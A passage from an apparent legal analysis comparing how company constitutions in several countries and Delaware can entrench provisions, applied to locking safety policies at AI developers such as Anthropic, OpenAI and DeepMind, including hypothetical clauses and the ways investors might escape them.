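More importantly, section 136 has no equivalent of the rule in the *Companies Act 2006* that lets all the members together amend an entrenched article. On its wording, a buyer who acquired every share in the forest company would still need the trust's consent to remove the ban on selling. A court could intervene under section 233, which deals with oppressive conduct and lets the court order a company to adopt a new constitution.

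A dispute that reached the High Court of Australia (1939) shows why it helps to put such protection in the constitution itself. A company's articles let it remove a director early, subject to any agreement then in force. The company deleted that condition by special resolution, removed a director who had such an agreement, and gave notice ending the agreement. He sued for damages. The Supreme Court of New South Wales accepted that the company had the power to alter its articles. If changing that article had also required his consent, a special resolution alone would not have been enough to delete the condition.

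India's rule resembles the British one. Section 5(3) of the Companies Act 2013, in the text published by ICAI, the country's institute of chartered accountants, lets a company's articles set stricter conditions than a special resolution for changing specified provisions. The 1956 Act had no such section, and the commentator Aditi Sharma suggests that India may have borrowed it from the UK. An existing private company needs every member's agreement to add such a condition, whereas a public company needs only a special resolution. If public companies also needed unanimity, no large one could in practice add one. The company must also notify the registrar under section 5(5), reproduced in Indian Kanoon's *Section 5(5) in The Companies Act, 2013* (2013).

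Section 5 does not mention removal by unanimous agreement. If the forest company's articles required the trust's consent, the trust could argue that even a sole owner must obtain it. The owner could reply that members who all agree should be able to change rules that exist to govern them. The wording favours the trust, but giving the trust a share as well would be safer.

Section 26A of Singapore's *Companies Act 1967* (Singapore Statutes Online, 1967) expressly allows a constitution to require more than 75% of the votes to change a rule, to set other conditions for changing it, or to prevent members from altering it in the usual way at all. Once formed, a company can add, alter or remove such an entrenching provision only if every member agrees.

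Oddly, this makes a high threshold harder to remove than the provision it protects. Suppose the forest company's constitution requires 90% of the votes to change the ban on selling. Shareholders with 95% can delete the ban, but they cannot delete the 90% threshold, because that requires all the members to agree. The founders would do better to provide that nobody may alter the ban. The other shareholders would have to remove that provision before changing the ban, and a founder with a single share could block its removal.

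Singapore once had provisions that members could not alter under the Act. According to the text of section 26 on Lawplayer, members can now change any that were in place immediately before 1 April 2004 if they all agree. A sole owner can therefore remove such a provision, as in Britain.

### A company that warns the public in its name

South Africa goes further. Section 15(2), in Acts Online's *Companies Act, 2008* (2008), lets a memorandum contain restrictive conditions, set extra requirements for changing them, and "prohibit the amendment of any particular provision". The section has no provision for all the shareholders to lift the prohibition together.

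In return, the company has to warn people. It must put "(RF)", for "ring-fenced", after its name under section 11(3)(b) of the amended statute, as reproduced in the law firm STBB's *Companies Act* (2025). If the founders leave the letters off, the registrar can insert them. The document the company files when it is formed must also draw prominent attention to each restriction and give its place in the memorandum. The same applies when the company adds a restriction later.

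CIPC's *Practice Note 4 of 2012* (2013), guidance from the South African registrar, explains why. The law used to treat anyone who dealt with a company as knowing what its public documents contained. The 2008 Act abolished that rule in general but kept it for restrictions that a company has flagged in its name and its filing. The registrar discourages companies from using the letters unnecessarily. A rule that required a special resolution before any sale of the forest would not call for them, but an outright ban would. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) still describes the letters as putting outsiders on notice.

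South African businesses use this device mainly to protect investments. Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr's *When and how to use a ‘ring fenced’ company in B-BBEE transactions* (2024), a law firm article, gives the example of an investor in a deal under the country's Black economic empowerment law, who may want a shareholder company to stay entirely Black-owned. The holder of a mining right might also want to stop its contractor from selling essential machinery. In each case, the memorandum can require that party's written consent.

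### How absolute is the South African ban?

The Act does not cover attempts by shareholders to delete the prohibition itself. Section 16, also on Acts Online, lets a company amend its memorandum by special resolution and makes no exception for provisions that the memorandum protects. Shareholders with enough votes might therefore argue that they can always amend it. The previous statute was clearer, because section 56 of Acts Online's *Companies Act, 1973* (1973) let members alter a special condition by special resolution "unless prohibited by the condition itself". Lawyers could argue either that dropping those words changed the law or that section 15(2) made them unnecessary.

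The second view seems stronger, since a power to prohibit amendment would achieve nothing if the usual vote could override it. The founders should still make the prohibition protect itself from amendment as well as the ban on selling. The Act also lets a court strike down arrangements designed to defeat its mandatory rules. But only the registrar, the takeover regulator or a stock exchange can ask for that, and a prohibition under section 15(2) uses a power the Act itself grants.

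Even under a permanent prohibition, a company must amend its memorandum if a court orders it to, and then needs only a board resolution. Shareholders may not be able to change the memorandum informally. Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr's *Can special resolution matters be passed by "unanimous assent"?* (2015) describes a 1975 appeal decision under the previous Act that held that amending the articles took a special resolution even if everyone agreed. An amendment normally takes effect ten business days after the registrar receives notice of it, unless the registrar endorses or rejects it sooner.

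The greater weakness is that shareholders can forgive a breach without amending the rule. Section 20(2), on Acts Online, lets them ratify by special resolution an action that breached the memorandum's restrictions, unless it also contravenes the Act. *Corporate Governance 2025* (Katz, Morrison and Liebmann, 2025) gives the usual threshold for a special resolution as 75%, although the memorandum can raise or lower it.

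Suppose the forest company has 100 shares, and its memorandum prohibits both selling the forest and amending that rule. The board sells half the forest, and the holders of 80 shares then ratify the sale. The unalterable ban is still in the memorandum, but half the forest is gone. Ratification also removes the other shareholders' claim under section 20(6) for damages against anyone who caused the breach intentionally or through gross negligence.

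A shareholder who hears of the sale in time has a better chance, because section 20(5) lets any shareholder, director or senior officer ask the High Court to stop the company from breaking the restriction. Since the power to ratify refers to an "action", the shareholder could argue that the majority cannot approve a sale that has not yet happened. The conservation trust is not among those who can apply, so it would need to hold a share, put someone on the board, or rely on a separate contract with the company.

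The buyer also has some protection once the sale has gone through. A transaction is not void merely because the memorandum prohibited it. Because of the letters "(RF)", the law treats the buyer as knowing about the ban, which would help insiders who sue to block the deal. But section 20(5) preserves an outsider's claim for damages if the outsider acted in good faith and without "actual knowledge" of the restriction. A buyer who never opened the memorandum could argue that the letters alone did not give it actual knowledge.

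### Comparing the five

| Country | May directors bind their discretion? | What lock can the constitution contain? | Can all the members remove it together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes, for a transaction they honestly think serves the company | Extra requirements on top of a special resolution | Only by meeting the extra requirement |
| Canada | All the shareholders can take over the power and bind themselves | A higher vote in the articles, alongside a unanimous agreement that binds later buyers | They can end the agreement, but normally need the consent of any outsider who signed it |
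| India | Unclear, as the duty of independent judgment has no listed exceptions | Conditions stricter than a special resolution | Section 5 does not say |
| Singapore | Depends on case law | Stricter conditions or a ban on amendment | Yes |
| South Africa | Depends on their general duties | Stricter conditions or a ban on amendment, with a warning in the company's name | The Act does not say, but a special resolution can ratify a breach |

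South Africa offers the strongest lock on paper, because its statute is the only one of the five that both lets a company prohibit an amendment and gives members no express way to lift the prohibition. The main weakness is ratification by special resolution. The founders could reduce that risk by setting the threshold for special resolutions at, say, 95%, but a sole shareholder would still meet it.

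Australia's lock might protect the conservation trust better, although it sounds weaker. In Australia too, a sale that the constitution forbids is not void for that reason alone, but the Corporations Act does not expressly let 75% of the members ratify it. If the constitution required the trust's consent to any change, a sole owner who wanted to remove the ban would have to persuade the trust or a court.

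## How does Delaware law differ?

Anthropic and OpenAI are based in California but incorporated in Delaware, the state most large US companies choose, so Delaware law governs relations between their directors and owners. It protects a board from the owners better than British law does, but it subjects contracts that take power away from the board to closer scrutiny.

A Delaware company's main constitutional document is its certificate of incorporation, which lawyers usually call the charter. The company also has bylaws, which rank below the charter and cover more routine matters. Its shareholders are called stockholders.

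Section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, requires every company to be managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors" unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. A Delaware board gets its power to manage from the statute, whereas a British board gets it from the articles, which the members can rewrite. A Delaware company that wants to limit its board's power normally has to do so in the charter. If the charter gives a power to someone else, that person also takes on the board's statutory duties in using it, much as in Canada.

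### A board that could not act for six months

The leading case on restrictions outside the charter is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro* (1998). Quickturn made equipment for checking computer chip designs. Its competitor Mentor Graphics could not sell similar equipment in the United States because that equipment infringed Quickturn's patents. In August 1998 Mentor offered to buy Quickturn for $12.125 a share, about 50% above the market price, and said it would ask the stockholders to replace the board. Quickturn's directors thought the offer was too low.

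Quickturn already had a "poison pill", a plan that makes a hostile takeover prohibitively expensive, typically by letting every stockholder except the bidder buy new shares cheaply. A board can cancel its pill, so bidders often try to get directors elected who will cancel it. Quickturn's board changed the pill so that newly elected directors could not cancel it for six months if cancelling it would help whoever had backed their election. It also changed the bylaws to impose a delay of at least 90 days on any meeting that stockholders called. Together, the two changes would have delayed Mentor by about nine months.

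The trial court allowed the delay to the meeting but struck down the six-month rule as an excessive response to the bid. The Supreme Court also struck down the rule, but for a simpler reason. Section 141(a) gives a newly elected board full power to manage the company, and Quickturn's charter did not limit that power. The rule suspended only one power for six months, but the board needed that power to negotiate a sale of the company, which the judges considered fundamentally important to stockholders.

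English judges reached a similar result in *Lee Panavision* by asking whether the outgoing directors had tried to defeat the members' choice of a new board. The Delaware Supreme Court did not have to examine the directors' motives. It struck down the rule even though the trial judge had accepted that the directors reasonably feared stockholders would sell too cheaply. A Delaware board that banned its successors from changing a safety framework for six months would therefore have a problem even if it expected no takeover bid.

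### A founder with 18 vetoes

Almost every contract restricts a future board in some way, so *Quickturn* cannot mean that every such restriction has to be in the charter. A dispute about an investment bank forced the courts to consider which restrictions do.

Kenneth Moelis founded the bank in 2007 and sold shares in it to the public in 2014. The day before trading began, the company signed an agreement with him and entities he controlled. The agreement required the board to get his consent for 18 kinds of decision, including borrowing more than $20 million, appointing senior officers, paying dividends, adopting a budget and renaming the company. It also let him choose candidates for a majority of the board's seats.

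At first the agreement made little practical difference, because Moelis controlled about 97% of the votes. By early 2024 he had only 40.4%, but he still had his vetoes. They would last as long as he met certain conditions, such as keeping a minimum shareholding.

A pension fund that owned shares challenged the agreement in court in March 2023. The company argued that an exclusive supply contract also limits a board's choices, and nobody thinks such contracts are invalid. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024), Vice Chancellor Laster of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, answered that judges can tell the two kinds of contract apart. Section 141(a) restricts contracts about a company's internal government but not ordinary commercial contracts. The only parties to this agreement were the company, its founder and his entities. It was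 not connected to any commercial deal, and the board could not end it.

Laster then asked whether the agreement substantially limited the directors' freedom to decide management policy. He found that the 18 vetoes together plainly did, and said the directors managed the company only to the extent that Moelis let them. He also struck down a term that required the board to recommend Moelis's candidates to the stockholders, though he saw nothing wrong with letting Moelis name them. He did not decide whether any one veto would have been invalid alone, so his ruling did not rule out a narrow veto over changes to a safety policy.

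The company could have used its charter to give Moelis most of what he wanted. The board could even have issued him a single "golden share" with special voting rights, because the terms of such a share become part of the charter. Laster acknowledged that some people might find it bizarre for the law to forbid one method and allow the other.

### The legislature steps in

Agreements like this had become common, and Delaware's legislature acted quickly to protect them. Section 122(18), in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter II. Powers*, took effect on 1 August 2024. It lets a company promise a current or future stockholder, by contract, that it will not do certain things, or will not do them without someone's consent. The board decides the minimum that the stockholder must give in return. If the company breaks the contract, the stockholder can seek the usual contractual remedies.

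The section does not make a term enforceable against the company to the extent that the term conflicts with the charter or would be unlawful if it appeared there. The section also does not mention directors' fiduciary duties, so a stockholder could still argue that the board breached them by signing. A British director can have a similar problem, since an agreement that satisfies section 173 may still breach another duty.

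The new section did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the Moelis case continued under the old law. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision. Justice Traynor's opinion in *Moelis & Company v. West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* (2026) relied on the distinction between void and voidable acts. A void act is one a company could never lawfully do, and a stockholder can challenge it however much time has passed. A voidable act is one the company could have done by a proper method, and anyone who objects must do so without unreasonable delay.

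The pension fund could not identify any rule that would have stopped the company from putting the same terms in its charter, so the terms were voidable at most. The fund had bought its shares in 2014, when the agreement was already public, but waited more than eight years to sue. Courts normally allow three years for a claim of this kind. The fund argued that the agreement broke the law again every day, but Traynor replied that the only wrongful act the fund alleged was the signing in 2014.

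The court did not decide whether the vetoes were valid. The judgment that relied on Laster's distinction between internal government and commerce therefore no longer stands, but no higher court has rejected the distinction. The question still matters for contracts with outsiders, but it matters less for contracts with stockholders now that section 122(18) covers them.

Traynor's reasoning left open later challenges to how a board applies a valid agreement, but these may be difficult. According to Ervine on the DealLawyers.com blog, the same court later rejected a challenge to another company's consent rights because the complaint did not allege that anyone had exercised them. An unused veto can still influence a board for years, because directors may avoid proposing something they expect the holder to refuse.

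### The same safety promises in Delaware

If a Delaware developer made the same testing contract with the hospitals, section 141(a) would be unlikely to invalidate it, because the contract is an ordinary sale with a condition attached.

A promise to a charity that pays nothing for it is more doubtful. If the charity can veto every release, the contract looks more like a way of governing the company than a commercial deal. A charity with no shares, and no plans to acquire any, could not rely on section 122(18). A stockholder who sued in time could argue that the contract took away a central part of the board's job.

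The charity could improve its position by buying one share before it signs. The company could then promise it, as a stockholder, not to release a model without its consent. Holding a share might make a doubtful contract valid in Delaware, but it would not in Britain. The statute also seems to allow a contract that gives the veto to an expert laboratory, because the "persons or bodies" whose consent the company needs do not have to be parties to it.

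### Owners cannot rewrite the charter alone

Members of a British company can change the articles by special resolution even if every director objects. In Delaware, the board has to act first. Under section 242, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*, the directors pass a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable, and the stockholders then vote on it. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242* explains that stockholders therefore cannot start the process or amend a charter against the board's will.

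Suppose an investor buys 80 of an AI developer's 100 shares and wants to delete a rule that requires outside testing. If the developer is British and has not entrenched the rule, the investor can delete it alone. If the developer is a Delaware company with the rule in its charter, the investor must first persuade the directors or replace them.

However, the Delaware rule is easier to remove once the board agrees. By default, removal then requires a majority of the outstanding shares, whereas British law requires 75% of votes. An investor with 51 of 100 shares would therefore have enough in Delaware.

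The need for board approval can also work against safety. If a British board weakens its testing policy, members with 75% of the votes can put a stricter rule in the articles or, under the default articles, order the directors to restore the old policy. Unless the board cooperates or the charter gives them that power, Delaware stockholders can do neither and would have to elect different directors.

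Section 102, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter I. Formation*, lets a company make its charter harder to change by requiring a larger vote of the stockholders, the directors or both. The charter could require 90% of the shares to approve any change to the testing rule. Section 242(b)(4) automatically protects that 90% requirement from repeal by a smaller vote, much as Australian law does. Section 102 also lets a charter provision depend on outside facts, including another body's decision, as long as the charter clearly explains how. The charter could therefore bar the company from releasing a model until a named laboratory has found that the model passed a specified test.

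As in Britain, an independent safety body could hold a single share with a veto over changes to the testing rule. Because the share would be a class of its own, section 242(b)(2) would also give the body a separate vote on any amendment that adversely changed the share's special rights.

But a merger might get round that protection. Laster points out in his footnotes that in 1936 the Delaware Supreme Court stopped a company from amending its charter to remove preferred stockholders' right to unpaid dividends, but in 1940 it let another company remove such a right through a merger. A developer might similarly merge into a new company whose charter had no testing rule. The safety body should therefore have a class vote on mergers as well, which Laster thought would be valid if it was worded properly.

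### Directors whom the owners cannot dismiss

By default, the holders of a majority of a Delaware company's shares can remove any director without giving a reason, as members of a British company can. The investor with 80 shares could replace the board, and the new directors could propose deleting the testing rule. Needing the board's approval would therefore delay the investor only briefly.

A staggered board makes the delay much longer. Section 141(d) lets a company divide its directors into as many as three groups and elect one group each year. Unless the charter provides otherwise, stockholders can then remove directors only for cause, which generally means serious misconduct rather than a disagreement about policy. If a board has nine directors in three equal groups, the investor can replace three at the next annual meeting but won't have a majority until it replaces three more a year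 later.

For a staggered board to work as a lock, the charter should establish it and fix the number of directors. If the bylaws did this instead, the investor might amend them to end the staggered terms, or to add seats and fill them with allies.

British companies can also have directors retire in rotation, but this gives the directors little security because the members can still remove them early under section 168. A staggered board can give an AI developer more time in a takeover, but it equally protects directors who want to abandon a safety policy that the stockholders want to keep.

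In Delaware, when one class of stockholders elects a director, only that class can also remove the director without cause. If a safety body holds a class of shares that entitles it to elect three of five directors, investors who own all the other shares cannot remove those three for making decisions the investors dislike. A British company could give a safety body the same right to appoint directors, but the other members could remove those directors by ordinary resolution unless the articles gave the safety body extra votes, as in *Bushell v Faith*.

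### A public purpose that few people can enforce

An ordinary British company can put a public purpose in its articles. Delaware has a special type of company for this, the public benefit corporation. It can make profits and sell shares, but its charter must name at least one public benefit to promote. Under section 365, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

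Like a public purpose in British articles, this gives directors a good defence if they delay releasing a profitable model, but it would rarely force them to delay. A disinterested director who makes an informed decision satisfies the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of the result. Two boards could examine the same test results, reach opposite decisions about releasing a model, and both satisfy the duty.

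The people who are supposed to benefit cannot sue, because directors owe them no duty under section 365. Stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement only if they together hold at least 2% of the shares. In a private company worth $100 billion, that stake is worth roughly $2 billion. Once the company's shares trade on a national exchange, a group with $2 million of shares can sue even if its stake is below 2%. Listing might increase the pressure on an AI developer to make money, but it would also let many more stockholders challenge the board for neglecting the company's public purpose.

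British law sets no minimum shareholding for members who want permission to sue on their company's behalf, though ClientEarth's holding of only 27 shares counted against it in the Shell case. In Delaware, a safety body with a single golden share would usually fall below the 2% threshold for suing to enforce the balancing duty, so it should rely on enforcing its own veto instead.

If the charter denies the company the power to release untested models, there may be another way to enforce that limit. Under section 124, a stockholder can ask a court to stop a company from doing something it has no power to do, and the 2% rule does not apply to that claim. Delaware's Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a company from carrying on unauthorised business, whereas no regulator enforces an ordinary British company's articles.

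The board and the holders of a majority of the shares can also remove the public purpose from the charter, unless the charter requires a larger vote. The table compares the two systems' default rules, except where it refers to a staggered board.

| Device | British company | Delaware company |
|---|---|---|
| Contract that binds the board | Usually valid if the directors honestly think it benefits the company and act for a proper purpose | Usually valid if commercial; a contract about how the company is governed is safest with a stockholder |
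| Changing the constitution | Members with 75% of the votes, with or without the board's support | The board proposes a change, then a majority of the shares must approve it |
| Removing directors | A simple majority of votes, at any time | A majority of the shares, but only for cause if the board is staggered |
| Stated public purpose | Directors must pursue it, but members with 75% of the votes can delete it | Directors must balance it against other interests, but the board and a majority of the shares can delete it |
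| Who can sue if the board neglects that purpose | The company, or any member who gets a court's permission | The company, or stockholders with enough shares to meet the threshold |

### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that has given an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect and remove a growing number of directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the plan as one director out of five, then two, then three. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic says they choose their own successors in consultation with the company.

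This arrangement makes good use of Delaware's rule that only the class that elected a director can remove that director without cause. But the Trust's Class T shares give it only notice of certain major actions, not a veto over them. Sufficiently large supermajorities of the other stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, though the required majority rises as the Trust gains influence. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Anthropic had not published the details needed to judge how easily stockholders could do this. The size of the required majority matters because a few large investors might be able to reach 75% together but not 95%.

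OpenAI gives control to a non-profit instead. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, under the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation held about 26% of the company but could appoint all its directors and replace them at any time. Delaware's Attorney General agreed not to object to the reorganisation, on conditions that went beyond the usual balancing duty. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation can also stop a model's release.

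OpenAI's safety committee therefore has more direct power over releases than Anthropic's Trust. The committee's independence depends on who sits on the Foundation's board. When the new structure began, the same people served on the Foundation's and the company's boards, except for the committee's chair, who served only on the Foundation's. The Foundation could dismiss the company's directors at any time, but nearly everyone voting on the dismissal would also be a company director.

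## Would a lock on safety policy at a British AI developer hold under pressure?

Google DeepMind is Britain's best-known AI developer, but a lock in its articles would achieve little because Alphabet, a Delaware corporation, owns the whole company through Google. A lock would be more useful at an independent developer, where founders, investors and outsiders may want different things.

### Who approves DeepMind's framework

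DeepMind's talks about a more independent structure failed in 2021, and its safety framework is now in effect a Google policy. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) promises a review at least once a year and says that "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review any updated version, but does not name them. The earlier *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) gave three internal councils as examples of bodies that would approve the company's response when a model came close to a dangerous capability.

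According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a forum inside DeepMind called Launch Review approves model releases. A separate council of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors advises on the long-term risks of advanced AI. So the public can identify the body that approves a release, but not the one that could approve a weaker safety framework. The framework also does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a member of GovAI's staff.

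All these bodies are part of Google or Alphabet. If DeepMind's British company adopted a safety article, its sole shareholder could delete the article under section 22 of the *Companies Act 2006*, however firmly the company had entrenched it.

### Three London developers

Stability AI, which makes image-generation software, is in the same position. An American company, Stability AI, Inc., owns all the shares in the British one, according to CompTrack's company-data page *STABILITY AI LTD*. Endole's *Stability Ai Ltd* dates the American company's control to 28 October 2024, when the founder, Emad Mostaque, stopped being a controlling owner.

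CompTrack's *WAYVE TECHNOLOGIES LTD* lists 104 shareholders in mid-2026 for Wayve, a British developer of self-driving technology. The largest are an investment vehicle of the Japanese group SoftBank, with 35%, and the co-founder Alex Kendall, with 8.2%. If votes follow shareholdings, SoftBank can block any special resolution, so Wayve could not add a lock without its agreement. A special share for a safety body would not be unusual in Wayve's structure, since Companies House's *Filing history for WAYVE TECHNOLOGIES LTD* records more than a dozen notices about the names of share classes in August 2025 alone.

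Ineffable Intelligence is the closest of the three to the developers that safety frameworks are written for. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), runs it and aims to build superintelligence. Another entrepreneur set up the British company in November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*). CorpSignals' *Ineffable Intelligence Ltd* listed one individual, presumably Silver, as holding at least 75% of the company in mid-2026.

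That fits the company's first funding round. Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) gives a valuation of $5.1 billion. If that includes the $1.1 billion raised, the new investors bought about 22% of the company. A founder with 75% of the votes can adopt a lock alone, but that will get harder as the company sells more shares. Silver has also promised to give away all the money he makes from his shares, but the pledge does not restrict how he votes.

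Ineffable's investors could also ask for a lock. One of them, Index Ventures, writes in *The Superlearner* that it "pushed hard on governance" before investing, but questions to a founder don't bind the company. *Sovereign AI Fund Backs Ineffable Intelligence* (Jenkins-Smalley, 2026) reports that the British state is investing too, jointly through the government's Sovereign AI Fund and the British Business Bank. The government already holds a special share in the engine maker Rolls-Royce, which cannot change certain articles of association without the government's consent. It could ask for something similar at an AI developer.

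Companies House publishes the articles of all these companies, so anyone can check there for a purpose clause or an entrenched provision.

### Three clauses

A hypothetical independent London developer has 1,000 ordinary shares, each carrying one vote. The founders hold 400 and investors hold 600. The company has also issued one safety share to a charity that works on AI risk. That share has no vote on ordinary business.

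The articles begin with a safety article:

> The company must publish a safety policy and may release models only as the policy allows. The board may strengthen the policy at any time but may weaken it only if the independent reviewer agrees in writing. The reviewer decides whether a change would weaken the policy.

A second article protects it:

> Members may change this article or the safety article only with 90% of all the votes in the company and the written consent of the holder of the safety share. That holder appoints the independent reviewer.

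Finally, the company signs a deed with a university, which agrees to provide testing staff worth £2 million a year:

> For five years, the company will not release a new model until the university has tested it and delivered a report. The company will pay the university £15 million for each model it releases without one.

The table shows what these clauses would do in six situations, before any improvements to the drafting.

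| Event | Safety article | 90% vote and charity's consent | Deed with the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board changes its mind | Stops the board from weakening the policy alone | Not needed | Still binds the company |
| Investors replace the board | Binds the new directors | Not needed | Still binds the company |
| Investors hold 75% of the votes | Would not survive alone | Protects the safety article | Still binds the company |
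| A buyer seeks every share | Would not survive alone | Works only if nobody can force the charity to sell | Still binds the company |
| The business moves to another company | Does not bind the other company | Does not bind the other company | Does not bind the other company |
| Insolvency approaches | Binds the directors, but probably not an administrator | Vulnerable to a court order | May become little more than a claim for money |

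### When the directors change

If the board changes its mind, the safety article is enough to stop it from rewriting the policy. The charity, as a member, could ask a court to enforce the article.

The board's best chance of getting around the lock is to apply the policy more loosely without changing its wording. DeepMind's framework, for example, leaves considerable room for this. When the company judges whether a release is acceptable, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If rivals have released equally capable models with few safeguards, it may conclude that its own release adds little risk. For misuse, the framework requires the company to assess safeguards before an external release, but not before internal use.

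The imaginary developer could write the same flexibility into its first policy, and the reviewer would then have nothing to veto. The charity should therefore insist that the reviewer approve the first version as well as later changes. The safety article should also specify whether "release" includes giving a model to the company's own staff, since a model can be dangerous before any customer sees it.

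A company can also reorganise its safety staff without changing the policy. In August 2026, Darth Sahara reported on a Russian technology site that Google was moving 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks from DeepMind to the unit responsible for public policy and government relations (*Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*). The move may not have weakened any tests, but a lock on the policy's wording would not have prevented it.

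If the investors use their 600 votes to replace the directors, the new board inherits the articles and the deed. It can still refuse to pay the reviewer or to hand over information. The company can discourage this by providing in the articles that it may not release a model until the reviewer has confirmed that the company followed the policy. Obstructing the reviewer would then delay the company's own products. The new directors could also offer the university a large research grant to cancel the deed, but they could not remove the safety article without the charity's agreement.

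### When investors hold 75%

Now suppose the founders sell some shares and the investors reach 750 votes. That would be enough to delete an ordinary safety article by special resolution, but deleting this one requires 90% of the votes (900) and the charity's consent.

The members could also escape the lock by moving the business to a new company. Under the Insolvency Act 1986, they can put a solvent company into liquidation by special resolution. A further resolution can let the liquidator transfer the business to a new company in return for shares, which go to the old company's members. The new company would not need a safety article. A member who objects can ask the liquidator either to drop the transfer or to buy out that member's interest, but the liquidator chooses which. The charity might therefore lose its veto and receive only a small payment.

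The drafter could block this route with weighted voting rights like those in *Bushell v Faith*, where a director's shares carried extra votes on a resolution to remove him. If the safety share carries a third of the votes on any resolution to wind up the company or approve such a transfer, the other members cannot reach 75% without the charity's votes.

### When a buyer wants every share

A buyer who acquires the 1,000 ordinary shares but not the safety share is still bound by the lock. If the buyer also acquires the safety share, it becomes the only member and can delete both articles the same day. Whether the lock survives a takeover therefore depends on whether the charity can refuse to sell the safety share.

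The greatest danger is probably a drag-along clause in the articles that the company's own investors propose. BVCA's *New Articles of Association* (2023), a template from the trade body for British venture capital, includes a "Drag Along Option". Clauses of this type let the holders of an agreed majority force the other shareholders to sell to the same buyer, so that a few small shareholders cannot block a sale. Unless the clause exempts the safety share, it could force the charity to sell that share too.

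The template also has a clause about new holding companies. Such clauses typically require shareholders to swap their shares for shares in a new parent. If the charity had to swap, the parent would become the developer's sole member, and the charity would instead hold a share in the parent, which might have no safety article. The safety share needs an exemption from this clause too.

A company normally adopts a template like this as a complete replacement for its old articles, by special resolution, which needs a 75% majority. At the imaginary developer, that majority would not be enough, because replacing the articles would repeal the protected ones. But lawyers hurrying to close a funding round could miss this. The charity should compare the new articles with the old ones before it signs anything, because by consenting to the whole package it could give up its veto.

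Without a drag-along clause, a buyer could try a squeeze-out. Under section 979 of the Act, a buyer who acquires at least 90% of the shares covered by a takeover offer, with 90% of their votes, can compulsorily buy the rest. If the offer covers several classes of shares, the buyer must reach 90% of a class before it can force the remaining holders of that class to sell. The safety share is the only one in its class, so the buyer cannot reach 90% of that class unless the charity accepts the offer.

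An ordinary share would be much less secure. If the charity held one ordinary share among 1,001, a buyer whose offer attracted 901 acceptances could force the charity to sell. The right to veto changes to the articles should therefore belong to a separate class of share rather than depend on the charity's membership alone.

The last route is a scheme of arrangement, a restructuring that binds everyone in a class if the class votes for it and a court approves it. The scheme needs the support of a majority in number of those voting, who must also hold at least 75% by value of the shares voted. Members vote in separate classes if their rights are too different for them to consult together sensibly. A charity with a veto and no financial stake has little in common with investors who want a good price, so a court would almost certainly treat it as a separate class. The buyer could propose a scheme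 for only the ordinary shares, but that would leave the lock in place.

The deed survives all three kinds of takeover because the company that signed it still exists. It matters more if a mistake in the articles lets the buyer acquire the safety share, but it still ends after five years.

### When the business moves

The developer's owners may be able to get around the safety rule without changing the articles, because the board could sell the models, code and computers to a sister company whose articles contain no such rule. British company law does not generally require members to approve a sale of the whole business by a private company, unless the buyer is one of its directors or someone connected with one. The directors would have to get a fair price, but the safety article would bind only the seller, which would have no models left to release.

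The charity could argue that the directors had used their power to sell for an improper purpose, namely to escape the safety article. It might succeed if the buyer was a shell company with the same owners. The argument would be much weaker if a large technology company had offered a good price and the board simply wanted the money. The deed would not help either, because the university's contract is only with the old company.

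The largest gap in the original clauses is that the developer could sell its models. The articles can cover most of this gap by requiring the charity's consent to a sale and defining "sale" widely. The venture capital template's definition of an "Asset Sale" is a good start because it can include an exclusive licence of intellectual property outside the ordinary course of business. Without those words, the developer could keep legal ownership of its models but give another company the sole right to use them. The definition should also cover transfers to subsidiaries and sales of a single important model.

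The charity could enforce this veto as Mr Salmon enforced his over property deals. It would have to act before the sale, because a buyer acting in good faith could probably keep what it had bought. The university's deed should separately forbid the company from transferring a model unless the recipient signs the same promises.

No clause can stop the researchers from leaving. Kahn reports that four of the six "cofounders" Ineffable announced in September 2026 had worked with Silver at DeepMind, part of a wider movement of researchers to new laboratories. Investors who dislike a lock could fund a new company and hire the team to build the next model there. Directors who helped to plan this while still in office could breach their duty to avoid conflicts of interest, and the old company would keep its code and patents. But if models go out of date within a year or so, last year's model may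 be worth little without the people who know how to build the next one.

### When the money runs out

In *BTI v Sequana* (2022), the UK Supreme Court explained how directors' duties change when a company is near insolvency. In May 2009 a company called AWA paid its only shareholder, Sequana, a €135 million dividend. AWA was solvent at the time, but might one day have to pay a large and uncertain bill for river pollution in the United States. It went into insolvent administration almost ten years later. BTI, which had taken over AWA's claims, sued the former directors for failing to consider creditors when they paid the dividend.

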